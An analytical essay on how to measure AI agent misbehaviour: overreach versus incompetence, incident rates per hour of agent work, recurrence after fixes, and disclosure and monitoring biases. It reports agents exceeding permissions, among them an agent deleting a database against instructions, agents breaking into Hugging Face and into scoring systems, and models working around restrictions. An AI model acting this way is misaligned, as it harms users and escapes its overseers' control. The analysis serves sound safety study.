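An incompetent agent causes damage because it misunderstands the situation or does the job badly. An agent that overreaches does something it had no permission to do, often skilfully, because that helps it complete the task. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database showed both faults, since it ignored an instruction and the deletion didn't help with its task. The break-in at Hugging Face was overreach, since less competent agents would have failed to get in.

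Greater capability should reduce incompetence, and the rising success rates suggest that it has. It is much less clear whether it also reduces overreach, though some evidence suggests that it might. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the more accurate agents broke rules on about 3% of tasks, compared with 12% for the others. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon overreaches less than an earlier model, but Mowshowitz explains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google means the model makes fewer attempts at tasks that can't be done. That improvement is useful, but it is little evidence of whether an agent will use a forbidden way to do a task that can be done. Mowshowitz also criticises Google for switching between older models in its comparisons so that the new one always wins.

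Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a capable model, in September, partly because it didn't keep to its scope and permissions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and does more than the job requires. That is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most other users' feedback was also negative.

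Persistence may explain why capability and overreach can grow together. To finish a long task, an agent has to try something else when its first approach fails. This habit is useful when the obstacle is a fault in the code, but it leads to overreach when the obstacle is a restriction. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI suspended an internal model that had worked around its restrictions in this way, then restored access under closer monitoring and said it had seen no serious recurrence, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI suspend un modèle après plusieurs contournements de ses garde-fous*.

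The amount of damage depends on how often an agent tries to get round a restriction and how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent tries in 1% of jobs and succeeds one time in ten, so that one job in 1,000 ends in a breach. If a new model tries half as often but succeeds 60% of the time, breaches rise to three jobs in 1,000 despite the fewer attempts. To keep breaches at the old rate, developers would have to cut attempts to a sixth of the original rate, or strengthen the restrictions as the agent becomes more capable.

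Greater capability alone therefore doesn't stop agents from overreaching. Training might, since Kutasov and colleagues used it to reduce some kinds of severe misbehaviour that they hadn't trained on directly. But developers who train only for success on longer tasks may make overreach more common, especially if they reward the agent for results without checking how it got them.

### Incidents per hour of work

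A list of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). But OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. If the number of incidents had stayed the same, the rate per hour of agent work would have fallen by 91%.

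Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and their agents do as much work per researcher as OpenAI's. The agents would work about 120,000 hours in May and nearly 1.4 million in October. If there were two serious incidents in each month, the rate would fall from one per 60,000 hours to one per 680,000. The company's safety team would see a big improvement that newspaper readers would miss if they saw only the number of incidents.

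People outside the company are harmed by the total number of incidents, which rises if agents' work grows faster than the incident rate falls. The rate is better evidence of whether fixes are working, so regulators have good reason to watch both.

The danger of an hour of agent work also depends on the task. An agent summarising meeting notes can do much less harm than one testing a network's security. If a company gives agents more summaries to write, its overall incident rate falls even if the security work is as dangerous as before. The hours therefore need to be grouped by what the agents could access and change.

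Incident counts also need to be broken down by model. In the week after OpenAI placed further security restrictions on its Astra models in August, the processing power those models used in one kind of training fell by 59%. Researchers shifted most of it to other models, so the total hardly changed. Someone counting incidents for the whole company could mistake that shift for an improvement in Astra, or for a fault in the models that replaced it.

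Even the number of incidents depends partly on how they are counted. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. Counting it as one makes more sense when estimating how often things go wrong, because the agents were in contact and their actions weren't independent. But the number of agents still matters when judging how severe the attack was.

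### The same failure after a fix

A company that has fixed one kind of failure should watch for it to recur. If the failure used to happen once in every 100,000 hours of work, the rule of three calls for about 300,000 hours without one, long enough for the old rate to have produced about three, before the company can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Agents now work 11 times as many hours as in May, so the wait is much shorter, as long as the extra hours carry the same risk.

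Whether the two October cases count as a recurrence depends on how OpenAI describes the failure its controls after July were meant to prevent. They are a different problem if that failure was agents breaking into systems to learn how an evaluation was scored, but if it was agents exceeding their permissions, the problem has recurred within three months. The broader description is closer to what users care about, and by that standard the controls so far look more like patches than lasting fixes. Two cases can't show whether the problem became rarer, though. An incrementalist could reasonably answer that a fix that prevents nine out of ten such failures would still leave some to report.

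Replit's separation of live and development databases is easier to judge, because we can check whether agents that should be working on development databases still damage live ones. The separation should keep those agents from deleting live data even if the model behaves badly.

### What companies disclose, and when

The most recent months nearly always look safer than they were, because incidents take time to come to light. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. Suppose a company has ten incidents every month and publishes two of them in the same month, five within three months and nine within six. In October, its list would show nine incidents for April, five for July and two for October. The company would appear to be improving rapidly although nothing had changed. A fair comparison allows each month the same amount of time for incidents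 to be published, for example by comparing the May incidents published by August with the August incidents published by November.

Better monitoring distorts the record in the opposite direction. After the July break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its systems. If a company's monitors catch 40% of incidents before such a change and 80% after, the company can halve the real number of incidents and still record as many as before. Companies that disclose a lot can therefore look worse than those that monitor less carefully or publish less. One way to correct for this is to plant harmless test incidents and count how many the monitors catch.

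Several of the figures needed to calculate a proper rate are not public. OpenAI has published agent work per researcher, but not the total hours for all its agents that could be matched to the 19 published cases, or how many of those hours involved access to outside systems. Companies also don't regularly publish how many attempts their safeguards blocked, which would show whether agents are trying to overreach less often or only failing more often. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released success rates by task length like OpenAI's, and Anthropic had METR remove some of the key findings from METR's study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Much less is known about businesses that only use agents. An airline whose agent cancels the wrong tickets may treat it as an ordinary customer complaint, and outsiders are likely to hear of it only if a passenger goes public, as Lemkin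 did.
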